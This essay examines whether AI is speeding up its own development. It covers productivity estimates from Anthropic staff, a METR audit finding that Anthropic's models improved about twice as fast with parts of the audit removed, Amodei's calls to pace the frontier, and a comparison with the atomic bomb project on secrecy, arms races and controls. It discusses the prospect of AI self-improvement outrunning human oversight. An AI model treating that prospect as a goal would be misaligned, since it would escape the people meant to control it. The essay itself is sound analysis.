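The figure of 9 per cent per index point comes from estimates by Anthropic's own staff. In early 2025 there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known study found that it slowed them down. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers believed that Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 index points over that period, and a 9 per cent rise for each point compounds to about a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and they point out that labour is only one input to research.

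The conclusion is less certain than the two percentages imply. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort still triples, the required gain falls from 15 per cent to about 7, and the loop is already strong enough. The required gain could equally be higher than 15 per cent, because if total research effort is more than tripling, each unit of it is achieving less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

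The model also assumes that a better algorithm helps as much on a small computer as on a large one. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues contradicts this, since much of the past gain from better algorithms appeared only at large scale. In that case, automated researchers could produce excellent algorithms that help little until somebody adds computing power.

An acceleration might also remain narrow. AI could become much better at tasks that a program can check, including the design of algorithms, without improving much at messier work. Its measured capabilities would then rise steeply while national output hardly changed. The acceleration could also be brief if AI sped up one part of the training process and left another as slow as before.

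In a 2026 note for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two members of the team cautioned against reading the result as reassurance. They wrote that the evidence for bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Amodei's reading and the METR report

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more alarming view three days before the date on that paper. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the industry must slow down.

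The two views are compatible, because AI can make research much faster while the loop is still too weak to run without more chips and people. Their proponents disagree about how worried to be about the trend, and in September outsiders had little evidence of what was happening inside the companies.

In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation it had carried out at Anthropic between August and October. METR estimated that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On these figures, without AI's help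 Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4. One of the recent models came from a much larger training run, and Ord treats its high score as a single jump rather than a steeper trend.

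METR's defenders reply that the scores were not its main evidence. But few people can judge the other evidence, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what the investigators had found most informative. There is good evidence of some acceleration, but outsiders must largely take the figure of two on trust.

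A doubling is also only a single step unless it continues. The surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, for example, did not last. For acceleration to sustain itself, each model would have to speed up research by more than the one before. There is a hint of this in METR's interviews and informal polls. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. If the new model scores no more than five index points higher, that doubling would meet the requirement of 15 per cent per point. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, so these estimates are a reason to measure the effect properly rather than evidence that the threshold has been passed.

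METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has reached a threshold it had set for itself, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one.

### The bomb as an analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared self-improving AI to a pile of uranium reaching critical mass. By this analogy, adding intelligence to a machine may do little until the machine can improve itself, and progress may then far outpace its builders. Grace warned in 2015 that the analogy concerns what happens inside a single pile. It gives no reason to expect AI to arrive in a jump like the atomic bomb's jump in explosive power, which has no obvious counterpart in AI.

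The threshold partly carries over from uranium to AI. Each fission in uranium must cause more than one other, just as the three links of the loop in the model of Cunningham and colleagues must multiply to more than one. But a uranium reaction below the threshold dies out, whereas AI progress below it can continue as long as companies buy more chips. Above it, a chain reaction with a constant multiplier grows exponentially, while AI capability in the model would grow at a rising percentage rate until some bottleneck weakened the loop.

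The two cases also differ in what people can measure. Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as it built the first reactor, so it could tell how close the reactor was to a self-sustaining chain reaction. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no direct evidence on the link from AI capability to research effort.

Leo Szilard hid his patent on the chain reaction to keep a dangerous method from rivals, and secrecy has returned for the same reason. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals from METR's report partly by arguing that the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. Secrecy also protects a company's commercial lead, so outsiders can't easily tell which purpose a particular removal serves.

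The argument for racing to build AI also resembles the argument for building the bomb. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls stopping AI infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. Many of the bomb's makers joined the project because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Fear of a rival can start a race even when the rival is far behind, and the race may continue even after people learn this.

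Rivals will not give up an advantage until they can trust each other to comply. That problem defeated the Baruch Plan, and proposals to control artificial intelligence face it too. Amodei's plan starts with a step that one company can take alone, giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. He models these evaluators on the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The plan later calls for agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments, including authoritarian ones. In November he also proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. A company that goes first may build some trust, but this doesn't solve the harder problem of how rival states can verify each other's compliance.

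Control of materials is less promising for AI than it was for the bomb. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and physics fixes the critical mass for a given design and density. Advanced chips are also scarce and hard to make, and Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting their export to China. But better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026 they cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700. Export controls can delay a rival at the frontier, where the demand for chips keeps growing, but they cannot keep a given level of capability scarce for long.

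A bomb also has only one use, though the physics behind it has others. The same AI model can find a flaw in a hospital's software for an engineer who wants to repair it or for a criminal. John von Neumann thought nobody could separate the useful techniques from the harmful ones, and this is truer of AI than of nuclear technology, where governments could restrict weapons without closing power stations.

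Finally, the American government owned the atomic bomb project, while private companies lead in AI. These companies need customers, investors and sites for their data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The wartime builders of Oak Ridge did not face this obstacle. Commercial motives also make the companies' warnings harder to believe. After Anthropic called in June for the option of a slowdown, David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, mocked it for comparing AI to nuclear weapons and then racing ahead, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal cost-free rhetoric before a stock market listing. James Franck and his colleagues had no such financial interest when they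 warned of an arms race in 1945, but the government did not follow their advice either.
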